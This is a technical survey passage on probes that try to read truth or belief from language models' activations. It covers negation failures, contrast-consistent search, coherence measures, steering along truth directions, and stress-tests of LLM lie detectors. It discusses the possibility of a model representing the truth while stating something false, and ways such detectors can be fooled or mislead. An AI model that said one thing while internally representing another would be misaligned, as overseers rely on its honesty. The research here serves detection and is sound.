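Before proposing their four criteria, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) retested this probe in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilding it for a larger model, Meta's LLaMA 30b. They added 10,000 statements about capital cities, tried three late layers and kept the best of ten probes for each layer. On the original kind of statement, their probes scored about as well as Azaria and Mitchell's.

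They then negated some of the statements about science and companies. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and its label changed from true to false. They tested two sets of probes on these sentences. They had trained the first set only on affirmative statements about other topics. They had trained the second on all the affirmative statements, including the originals of the test sentences, and on negated statements from the other topic. For the test on scientific facts, these were 550 negated statements about companies.

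| Test statements | Probe's training | Percentage correct across the three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | affirmative, other topics | 81–83 |
| Negated scientific facts | affirmative, other topics | 37–41 |
| Negated scientific facts | all affirmative, plus negated companies | 53–60 |
| Companies | affirmative, other topics | 72–77 |
| Negated companies | affirmative, other topics | 43–56 |
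| Negated companies | all affirmative, plus negated facts | 57–63 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored 50%. The probe scored 37%, which means that it often gave a sentence and its negation the same label. If it had always done so, it would have got only 18% of the negated sentences right, because it got 82% of the affirmative ones right. If it was as likely to repeat a correct label as an incorrect one, it repeated the label about 70% of the time, when it should always have switched.

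The second set of probes had trained on "The earth orbits the sun" with the label "true", and a probe that had partly memorised this would tend to get the nearly identical negation wrong. A fairer test might have shown a better recovery, but a probe that had found the model's own record of truth shouldn't have needed extra training to cope with "not". LLaMA itself may have handled negation badly, in which case even a perfect reading of its beliefs would score badly. That seems unlikely for sentences this simple, though the scores alone don't rule it out.

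### A probe for words that go together

A probe could fail in this way if it detected only a simpler property than truth, such as whether a city and a country often occur together in text, and classified a sentence as true when they do.

| Statement | Truth value | Often together? | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripoli is a city in Libya. | true | yes | true |
| Tripoli is a city in Canada. | false | no | false |
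| Tripoli is not a city in Libya. | false | yes | true |
| Tripoli is not a city in Canada. | true | no | false |

The probe gets every affirmative sentence right (AUROC 1) and every negated one wrong (AUROC 0).

Azaria and Mitchell made false statements by substituting a value from another row of the table, which usually produces an unfamiliar pairing. This would have raised such a probe's accuracy. Testing it on a topic left out of training would not have exposed the problem, because familiar pairings occur across topics, such as Tripoli with Libya, hydrogen with the number 1, and a company with the country of its headquarters.

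Language models do seem to be sensitive to such pairings. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two other models stated higher confidence and were more consistent over ten attempts when the things named in the question and the answer appeared together more often in Wikipedia. These results are about the models' answers, so they don't establish what a probe reads from activations.

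The real probes can't have relied on familiar pairings alone, or they would have scored far below 37% on negated facts. Azaria and Mitchell's probe gave "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" a score of only 0.08, although her name and profession are surely a familiar pairing. Another explanation of the failure is that the direction separating true from false sentences may differ between affirmative and negated sentences.

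### Properties that coincide with truth

A probe could also have done well on the original statements by tracking a property other than familiar pairing. Levinstein and Herrmann list several, including "true and contains no negation", "true and expressed in the style of Wikipedia", "true and commonly believed" and "believed by person X". Testing on new sentences can sometimes distinguish between these. A probe for "true and contains no negation" would label every negated sentence false and get about half of them right. A probe for familiar pairings fits the scores on negated facts better.

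Researchers can't remove every such property by choosing better sentences, because they need labels they can trust. They can separate truth from common belief by adding well-documented misconceptions, but to separate it from scientific consensus they would need statements that they know to be true and that scientists reject, and they have no reliable supply of those. Mistaken labels make the problem worse, because if enough of them follow popular opinion, a probe for common belief will score higher than a probe for truth. Azaria and Mitchell's list of facts, for example, included the claim that humans have five senses, which is at best debatable.

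One response is to train a model in an artificial world. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) notes that natural text mixes truth with style, topic and frequency, and describes a toy world in which each subject has exactly one correct attribute. A controlled fraction of the training examples pair the subject with a random attribute instead. True and false statements were linearly separable in the resulting model, much as they are in large models. The toy world removes differences of style and topic, but the correct attribute is still the one that appears most often with its subject, so the true pairings are also the most familiar ones.

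A more direct approach is to build tests that set truth against another property the probe might be detecting. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, did this for eight earlier probes. In one test, the prompt contained questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers, which made a false answer to the next question more probable than the true one. In another, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice was between "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, and "[11]", which is false but follows the instruction. A third test set truth against the beliefs of a character the model was playing. Every probe failed at least one test.

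A new linear probe passed all three tests after training on data that included simple facts whose answers conflicted with an instruction. So researchers can deal with a rival property once they have thought of it, but passing these tests doesn't rule out properties that nobody has tested.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe could also get a high score by computing the truth of each sentence itself. Suppose a language model's activations record that "Tripoli" and "Canada" don't go together and, separately, that the sentence contains "not". A sentence about a city is true if the pairing is familiar or the sentence contains "not", but not both. A linear probe can't apply this rule to two separate yes-or-no features, but a small neural network can. With enough negated sentences in its training data, a neural network probe could label all four Tripoli sentences correctly even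 if the language model had never combined the two features.

A probe can also memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identified parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of an older language model called ELMo. They introduced a control task in which each word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 labels at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. The labels have no connection with grammar, so a probe can do well only by memorising which label goes with which word. They then defined

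selectivity = percentage correct on the real task − percentage correct on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 on parts of speech and 71.2 on the random labels, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 on parts of speech but 92.8 on the random labels, a selectivity of 4.5, so its success on parts of speech is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered the part-of-speech score only to 97.2.

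Azaria and Mitchell ran a similar check by shuffling the true and false labels. Their network then fitted only 62.5% of its training data, compared with 86.4% for the real labels. This gap and the tests on new topics make it unlikely that memorising explains their results.

The random-label control is imperfect. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74% on random labels, only 20 points below its score on parts of speech, although it was the most selective method on other tests. This is probably because activations encode which word is present, so a probe can partly recover the label assigned to each word even when the labels are random.

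A larger limitation is that a truth probe can be highly selective without detecting truth. The probe for familiar pairings, for example, would do well on affirmative sentences and badly on shuffled labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, but it goes too far in taking high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the property in question. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "selectivity" for a different requirement, that a probe should not label statements as true or false when they are neither.

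### When the probe and the output disagree

Azaria and Mitchell's title suggests that a model may write a statement it knows is false. Their probe was more accurate than the model's own answers, but this could have several explanations. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared linear probes with the answers of two models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. For example, when asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.7, while the probe gives "yes" a 0.1 chance of being correct.

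Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements into three kinds:

- **Confabulation:** the model is confident in a wrong answer and the probe is unsure.
- **Heterogeneity:** the probe does better on some questions and the model's output on others.
- **"Deception":** the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong.

Only the last kind looks like a model that represents the truth but writes something else. Liu and colleagues do not think even this is enough to show that a model believes one thing and chooses to say another. This kind was common only on CREAK, a set of factual claims written by crowdworkers, where the probes also made many errors. On that set, GPT-J's answers were 50.4% correct and the probe's were 71.0%. On general yes-or-no questions, the gap was less than one percentage point.

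Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that answers they gave a 70% chance of being right were right about 70% of the time. This is unsurprising, since the probes had trained on many labelled answers and the models had received none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of data, its answers beat the probe's on two of the three sets. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices well by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong, where the forecasts wouldn't be the uncle's opinions.

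The outputs also contained information that the probes missed. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% correct and the probe's were 88.6%, but a weighted average of their probabilities reached 90.5%. So these probes hadn't found a single record of truth behind everything the model got right. The two models are small and old, and Liu and colleagues used only one prompt format for each experiment, so the proportions may not hold for current systems. Distinguishing the three kinds of disagreement is still useful, because a researcher who suspects a model of lying has to rule out the other two.

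### What accuracy rules out

Accuracy is still useful for ruling out decoders that don't track truth. When Azaria and Mitchell trained the same network on activations from BERT, an older model, it averaged 54% correct. There is little point in testing a decoder this inaccurate for coherence or use, although another decoder might succeed on the same activations.

A low accuracy score isn't always a reason to discard a probe, however. A probe that correctly reads a model's false belief is marked wrong, so judging by accuracy could mean rejecting a good probe on subjects where the model is mistaken. And a probe that gets 37% of negated sentences right is clearly tracking something other than truth.

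## Coherence alone: a probe trained only on consistency

Azaria and Mitchell needed thousands of statements already labelled true or false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a truth direction without labels. They worried that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and that one trained to please raters may make errors the raters can't detect. In such cases, people's labels may be wrong too.

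Burns and colleagues' method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe only to be consistent and confident. If the probe scores a statement near 1, it should score the negation near 0. They expected few properties other than truth to fit this pattern.

### How the method works

Researchers write out each yes-or-no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They run both texts through the language model and save the activation at the last token. One text in each pair is true and the other is false, but the researchers train the probe without labels showing which is which.

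The texts also differ in their last word, which is "Yes" in one and "No" in the other. A probe that detected only this word would be perfectly consistent but useless. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalise the activations by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. This gives both groups the same average. For example, if the "Yes" activations average (5, 1), then (6, 0) becomes (1, −1).

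The probe is an ordinary linear probe. If it gives the "Yes" text a score of p⁺ and the "No" text a score of p⁻, its loss on that question is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two scores add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by giving every text a score of 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises a pair in which neither score is close to 0. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0 + 0.25. The confidence loss alone would not be enough, because a probe could make it zero by giving every text a score of 0. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise the average loss.

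The trained probe's answer is "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5. But consistency can't determine which end of the direction stands for truth. Burns and colleagues tried both labellings on each test set and kept the more accurate one, so no probe could score below 50%. They suggest that conjunctions could show which end stands for truth without labels.

CCS was tested with six models on ten sets of questions, including film reviews to classify as positive or negative and passages with yes-or-no questions. One model had trained on most of these sets. Across the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after an adjustment to make both answers equally common, and 83.7% for a linear probe trained with labels. The wording of the prompt also affected CCS less than it affected the models' answers. On GPT-J, the only one of the six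 with the basic design of current chatbots, CCS got 61.7%, compared with 56.0% for the model's answers.

When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This seemed to show that the model represented the truth while writing something else. But it behaved similarly when the added questions had correct answers, so the unusual prompt may simply have confused it.

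### Two probes with no loss

Suppose a character called Alice has a firm opinion on every question, and that one probe measures whether an answer is true while another measures whether Alice agrees with it. Each cell gives the scores for "Yes" and "No".

| Question | Truth | Alice agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is Toronto in Japan? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is seven larger than two? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

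For the question about Toronto, the losses are

Truth: [0 − (1 − 1)]² + min(0, 1)² = 0

Alice: [1 − (1 − 0)]² + min(1, 0)² = 0

The other rows work the same way, so both probes have an average loss of zero, although Alice is wrong about two of the three questions. Real probes never quite reach 0 or 1, but with scores of 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 1 and 0, both probes would still have the same loss, 0.0001.

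The loss excludes some characters, such as one with no opinion, but it can't exclude one who is opinionated, consistent and wrong. If Alice had no opinion about Toronto, she would agree with neither answer, and her scores of 0 and 0 would give a loss of 1.

The confidence loss causes another problem, which Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, so training pushes them towards 0.99 and 0.01 even if the language model is unsure. A CCS probe could therefore show at best which statements a model believes, not how strongly.

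### A test on simple negations

Levinstein and Herrmann also tried CCS on LLaMA 30b, using the affirmative and negated sentences about science and companies on which Azaria and Mitchell's probe had failed. The linear probes reached very low losses, between 0.002 and 0.004, but got only 53–56% of the sentences right. Since the method can't score below 50%, these scores are close to chance.

They also trained small neural networks in place of the linear probes. At two of the three layers, these networks learned to tell affirmative sentences from negated ones, which normalisation was supposed to prevent. Subtracting each group's average gives the two groups the same centre, but their activations can still be spread out differently, and a neural network can detect that. At the third layer, the network reached a low loss some other way and was no better at identifying true sentences.

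This result covers one model and one kind of sentence, and Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a better normalisation might work. Burns and colleagues also assume that a probe trained with labels could do well on the same activations, but Levinstein and Herrmann's labelled probes never got more than 63% of the negated sentences right, so LLaMA may have had no single truth direction for CCS to find. Still, the low losses show that a probe can satisfy the training objective almost perfectly while learning hardly anything about truth.

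### Any feature will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that what holds for Alice's opinions holds for any yes-or-no feature of the questions. Let h be 1 for questions that have the feature and 0 for the rest. The feature could be Alice's opinion or whether the question contains an even number of letters. A probe that gives "Yes" a score of h and "No" a score of 1 − h has a loss of

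[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

A second theorem covers probes whose scores lie between 0 and 1. Any such probe can be changed to give any other set of yes-or-no answers to the same questions by replacing both of its scores with 1 minus the score wherever its answer differs. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3, for example, become 0.1 and 0.7. Their sum goes from 0.2 above 1 to 0.2 below it, so the consistency loss stays the same. The original confidence loss would fall from 0.09 to 0.01, because it arbitrarily favours low scores. Farquhar and colleagues correct this bias, and under the corrected loss the new probe scores exactly the same as the old one.

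The theorems show that these probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe could compute them from a model's activations or that training would find them. CCS might still usually find truth in practice, but a low loss would not be a reason to think so.

In the same study, Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS on film reviews using Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the others, then trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting weights. The probes' accuracy at identifying whether reviews were positive fell to 50%, and many of them instead identified the added word every time. The activations still formed groups according to whether the review was positive, so the model had represented the property that CCS missed, but these groups were less prominent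 than those for the added word.

In a more realistic experiment, each prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her opinion of the review. The researchers chose that opinion at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion well and the review's actual sentiment badly. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not have tracked anyone's opinion. Alice's verdict contained the word "positive" or "negative", and the prompt ended with one of the same two words, so a probe could have predicted her opinion just by detecting whether the two words matched.

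This explanation fits a third experiment less well. The task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt included examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, where she answered wrongly on purpose because she disliked capitalism. The final text came without Alice's opinion, so the probes had none to match. Almost half of the CCS probes still gave the wrong answer Alice would have given for companies, while CCS did well on other topics.

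The result seems to depend on which difference between the paired activations is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) likewise points out that normalisation removes the difference between "Yes" and "No" but does not guarantee that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

Most of the benefit in the original results apparently came from comparing paired texts, and the consistency loss may have contributed little. Burns and colleagues had also tried a method that ignores consistency, which subtracts the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation for each question and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. It got 70.1% correct, only about one percentage point less than CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods gave the same answer more often than their scores alone would predict.

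Burns and colleagues suggest adding consistency requirements. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this would isolate a model's own knowledge, because representing what political groups and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and those beliefs can be consistent too. Burns has argued that there would be few such representations, so researchers could check them one by one, but Farquhar and colleagues expect many.

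### Measuring distance from coherence

Researchers can still use coherence to check a probe that they trained in some other way. The distance from coherence of a set of credences is its distance from the nearest set that obeys the probability axioms. For a claim and its negation, the coherent pairs are those that add up to 1. If the credences are a and b, let e = a + b − 1 be the amount by which they miss. The nearest coherent pair divides the correction equally between them:

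nearest pair = (a − e/2, b − e/2)

distance = √[(e/2)² + (e/2)²] = |e|/√2

If the credence is 0.9 in a claim and 0.3 in its negation, e is 0.2. The nearest coherent pair is 0.8 and 0.2, about 0.14 away. Two numbers chosen at random between 0 and 1 would on average be about 0.24 from the nearest coherent pair.

CCS's consistency loss for this pair is 0.2² = 0.04, twice the square of the distance. So CCS trains a probe to minimise the quantity that would otherwise measure its coherence. Finding that a CCS probe is coherent on negations therefore shows only that the training worked. The same result would be more informative for a probe trained on truth labels alone.

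The nearest pair isn't necessarily the right correction. Credences of 0.9 and 0.1 would also be coherent, as would 0.7 and 0.3, and the measure doesn't show which of the original credences was mistaken. A probe that scores every claim and every negation 0.5 has a distance of zero, which is one reason to measure accuracy as well.

Larger sets of credences have more room for error, so it helps to divide the distance by the square root of the number of credences, which gives the root-mean-square correction. For 0.9 and 0.3 it is 0.10, because each credence has to move by ten percentage points.

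Dies and colleagues used this measure in their study of belief stability. Almost no pair of statements was exactly coherent, but small corrections were usually enough to make them so. The test for exact coherence uses nine probabilities, those of P, x and the conditional "Given x, P" each being true, false or neither. Dies and colleagues count the conditional as true only if P is true, so it can't be more likely to be true than P. If "Paris is in France" has a 0.90 probability of being true and "Given that Oslo is in Norway, Paris is in France" has 0.94, the probabilities are incoherent. The conditional is also neither true nor false whenever x is false, so it must be at least as likely to be neither as x is to be false.

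When x is almost certainly true, these requirements mean that the three probabilities for the conditional have to match those for P almost exactly, so a small error in either estimate breaks the rule. Failing the exact test is therefore weak evidence that a model's beliefs conflict. The size of the correction also has limits as evidence, since Dies and colleagues warn that even a small correction could move a probability across their threshold for measuring stability.

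The results also depend on the probe. When Dies and colleagues used a simpler probe, based on the average activation for each class of statement, they found larger departures from coherence in the same models. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains the general problem using reported confidences. If these fit no single probability distribution, either the underlying beliefs are incoherent or the method of estimating them is unfaithful. The rule for conjunctions still applies when each question comes in a separate conversation.

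Comparing models gives some evidence that the stability scores aren't just noise. After allowing for how probable each statement was, Dies and colleagues found that 99% of model pairs tended to agree on which beliefs were unusually stable or fragile. The agreement was modest, with typical correlations between 0.23 and 0.31. Some of it could be due to using the same statements and the same kind of probe for every model.

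### Should a language model be coherent?

Calling incoherence an error assumes that a model ought to be coherent. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that whether it ought to be depends on how it was trained. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster is arational, because norms of rationality don't apply to it. They consider models with only pre-training arational too.

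Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that a belief is defective if it is false. You can imagine that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't, but there is something wrong with believing it. Pre-training adjusts a model's internal states to predict text, so a simple but false picture of the world wouldn't be defective if it predicted the text best. They conclude that even an internal model of the world isn't a set of beliefs if it comes from pre-training alone. Pre-training also gives no reason to demand coherence, since the model is supposed to learn from text that contains contradictions.

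Fine-tuning can change this. If raters reward truthful answers, the model's internal states acquire the added function of being true, and contradictory states can't all be true. Hofweber and colleagues think a camera, or training text that developers selected for its truth, could have the same effect. They acknowledge that raters actually reward answers they believe are true, and leave open how close the connection to truth must be.

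To apply norms to degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues also need a definition of a model's credence. They divide the probability that the model assents when asked whether p is the case by the probability that it either assents or dissents. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6, "no" has 0.2 and evasive replies have the rest, the credence is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The definition doesn't guarantee that credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1, so coherence still has to be tested. It also covers only what a model reveals in its answers, and they say that it wouldn't work for a model that lies.

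The case for coherent credences then comes from a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. For any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth whatever the facts turn out to be. The pair 0.9 and 0.3 illustrates this, with closeness measured by the sum of squared errors:

| Credences | Error if the claim is true | Error if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
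| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.28 |

The coherent pair does better by 0.02 in both cases, which is the square of its distance from the original pair. This gives any system that aims at true beliefs a reason to avoid 0.9 and 0.3.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim about pre-training. If truth can be the standard for an internal state only when the training process rewards truth directly, it's unclear how human beliefs qualify, since evolution selected for reproductive fitness. If it's enough that truth was a useful means to what was rewarded, some states of a pre-trained model might qualify too.

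Testing whether models obey the norm is also difficult. A fine-tuned model with contradictory beliefs may be irrational, or it may have correctly learned from contradictory text. To separate these explanations, researchers need training data whose coherence they control. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), a companion study by Hofweber and several colleagues, used such data and found that a model's probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in its training text. Hofweber and colleagues think this largely supports the idea that rational norms influence models. But a system that only modelled its text would show the same pattern, so the result doesn't seem to favour their interpretation.

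A developer could also train the language model itself to be coherent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a training objective based on Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in a claim and 0.3 in its negation would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true and 30 cents for one worth a dollar if it is false. They would spend $1.20 and get back a dollar either way. Avoiding such losses doesn't require true beliefs, so Alice could avoid them and still be wrong about Toronto.

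Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion doesn't depend on whether models ought to be coherent. If a pre-trained model's internal states were accurate, coherent, uniform and used by the model, Herrmann and Levinstein would call them belief-like. Hofweber and colleagues would deny that they were beliefs unless the developers had chosen the training text for its truth.

Dies and colleagues compared their 12 fine-tuned models with the pre-trained versions and found broadly the same differences in stability between subjects. Fine-tuning usually made beliefs more stable, but the size of the effect varied, and in some cases it made them less stable. These results don't suggest a sharp division between pre-trained and fine-tuned models.

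## One direction for truth: the experiments on statements about cities

Azaria and Mitchell's probe and CCS both failed on negated sentences. Either the probes were flawed, or the language models had no single truth direction. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for such a direction in Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They published the final version in 2024, and several later studies have reused their statements about cities.

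### Statements a model should know

Marks and Tegmark wanted statements so simple that a model's ignorance couldn't explain a probe's failure. Their main set has 1,496 sentences such as "The city of Baghdad is in China." Every city has more than 500,000 inhabitants and appears once with its own country and once with a wrong one. They drew each wrong country in proportion to how often it appeared in the true sentences, so that the country named would not indicate whether a sentence was true. If they had picked the wrong countries evenly, most sentences ending in "China" would have been true, because China has many large cities.

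They also wrote 354 statements about Spanish words ("The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'") and 3,960 comparisons of numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, half with "larger than" and half with "smaller than". They negated the city and translation statements with "not" and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or".

The negated sentences help separate truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the sentence false. Truth correlated with the logarithm of the probability this model gave the sentence at 0.85 across the affirmative city statements and −0.63 across the negated ones. A probe that only detected probable text would therefore do well on the affirmative statements and badly on the negated ones. As a further check, Marks and Tegmark collected 10,000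 passages that made no factual claim and ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely.

### Where the model records the answer

The researchers used activation patching to decide which activations to probe. They gave the model two city statements marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then changed "Chicago" to "Toronto", which makes the statement true, and saved every activation from that run. Finally, they reran the Chicago prompt many times, each time swapping in one saved activation, and measured how far the answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE.

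In the 13-billion-parameter model, three groups of activations had a large effect. One was at the city's name and probably recorded which city it was. Another was at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to write its answer. The third was at the last word of the statement and its full stop. Activations there can draw on the whole statement, so Marks and Tegmark took them to represent whether it was true and probed them, at layer 15 in this model. The largest model showed the same pattern for cities but not for Spanish translations, so the full stop may not always be the right place to probe.

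### Directions that start out opposed

They first looked for structure without training a probe. They used principal component analysis, which ignores the labels and finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. In the two larger models, the top two directions separated true from false statements within each of the simple sets. The main direction for cities also separated true from false statements in several other sets.

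In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, however, the false-to-true direction for negated city statements was opposite to the one for affirmative statements. The two directions were at right angles some layers later, and lined up later still. True and false statements using "larger than" and "smaller than" also separated in opposite directions in this model, but in the same direction in the largest model.

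Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happens because the model represents both truth and close association, such as that between Beijing and China. Association is positively correlated with truth in affirmative sentences and negatively correlated with it in negated ones. If association is more prominent in early layers and truth in later ones, the directions for affirmative and negated sentences should start out opposed and end up aligned.

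### A probe made from two averages

Their own probe needs almost no training. It takes the average activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and subtracts the average activation of the false ones, μ⁻:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

This is the mass-mean probe. The reason to prefer it to an ordinary linear probe is that the direction that best separates true statements from false ones can differ from the direction along which the model represents truth. Suppose two true statements have activations (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and two false ones have (1, 2) and (−3, −2). Within each class, the statements differ by (4, 4) because of an unrelated feature, such as length. The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the mass-mean direction is (2, 0). Adding this to either false statement's activation gives a true statement's activation. An ordinary linear probe would have the direction (1, −1), because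 this cancels the unrelated feature and sorts all four statements perfectly.

The mass-mean direction sorts only two of the four correctly here. When the test statements come from the same set as the training statements, Marks and Tegmark correct for this by using the spread of the activations within each class. On new sets they use the uncorrected direction.

On the two larger models, mass-mean probes did about as well as ordinary ones on new kinds of statement. Probes trained on both kinds of number comparison labelled over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, whichever method Marks and Tegmark used. Training on negated city statements as well as affirmative ones also improved transfer, mostly to negated translations. Probes trained on the likely and unlikely passages scored below chance on sets where the probable statements tend to be false, so the truth probes were detecting more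 than the plausibility of the text.

### Making the model treat false statements as true

These results concern accuracy and uniformity. To test use, Marks and Tegmark gave the model statements about Spanish translations and asked whether each was TRUE or FALSE. They added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of each false statement and subtracted it for true ones. They scaled each direction so that adding it would change the probe's output for the average false statement to its output for the average true one.

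Let D be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. The effect on false statements is

effect = (D for false statements after the push − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

Suppose D is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the push raises it to 0.45 for the false ones. The effect is then 1.05/1.4 = 0.75. An effect of 0 means the push did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it does real truths. These are the effects in the 13-billion-parameter model, with the effect of making false statements look true given first in each cell:

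| Probe's training statements | Mass-mean probe | Ordinary linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.13, 0.19 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.33, 0.52 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.28, 0.27 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.07, 0.13 |
| Likely and unlikely passages | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.05, 0.08 |

Because none of the probes had trained on Spanish words, the effects are strong evidence that a direction found on one subject influences the model's true-or-false answers on another. The two kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well, but the mass-mean directions had much larger effects, so a probe's score is a poor guide to whether the model uses its direction. Adding "smaller than" statements to the number comparisons likewise raised the probe's score on the Spanish translations but cut its effect on false statements by more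 than half.

The last row weakens the case that the direction represents truth. The mass-mean probe built from likely and unlikely passages was generally poor at separating true statements from false ones, yet pushing along its direction changed the model's true-or-false answers on false statements almost as much as pushing along the city direction. Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on the affirmative translations, so making a statement look plausible may have been nearly the same as making it look true. Repeating the test on negated translations, where truth and probability diverge, would have been more informative. The reported effects also lack a comparison with a random direction of equal size.

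The test covers only one use of a truth representation, since the prompt asked the model to judge whether a statement was true. In Herrmann and Levinstein's record-player example, the model has to use a belief about prices to make a further decision. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their statements can't be used to distinguish truth from common belief.

### One direction that ignores "not" and one that flips

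Marks and Tegmark's two features still needed a measurement of their own. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, supplied one using six subjects, including cities, animals and chemical elements, with every statement in an affirmative and a negated version. They mainly studied the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, at layer 12, and approximated each activation as

activation ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

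Here μ is the average activation for the set the statement belongs to. The number τ is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is 1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which always points from false to true. The vector t_P is a polarity-sensitive direction, which points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. Bürger and his co-authors found both vectors by minimising the squared error of the approximation.

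They then fitted the vectors to five subjects and tested them on the sixth. Along t_G, the AUROC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

The formula shows why training only on affirmative statements can produce a reversed probe. For affirmative statements, τp equals τ, so the average true activation differs from the average false one by 2(t_G + t_P). For negated statements the difference is 2(t_G − t_P). A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements therefore points along d = t_G + t_P, and the gap between true and false negated statements along that direction is

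2(t_G − t_P)·(t_G + t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The cross terms cancel, so the sign of the gap depends only on which vector is longer. If t_P is longer, the gap is negative, and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones.

For example, let t_G be (1, 0) and t_P be (0, k), and let each activation scatter around its predicted position with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The two middle columns give the average position of true statements along d, before any scaling. For false statements, the sign is reversed.

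| Length of t_P (k) | True affirmative | True negated | AUROC, affirmative | AUROC, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | −3 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

In the first row, the probe classifies almost all affirmative statements correctly and almost all negated ones incorrectly, so testing it only on affirmative statements would miss the failure. Training on equal numbers of both kinds solves the problem, because the average of t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P is t_G. So negated sentences can improve a probe even if they contain no new facts.

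A statement's position along t_P indicates whether the statement would be true without any "not" it contains. The coefficient of t_P, τp, is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan". The position therefore doesn't indicate whether a statement contains "not", as the name "polarity-sensitive" may suggest. A probe for familiar pairings, such as Paris and France, would separate these four statements in the same way.

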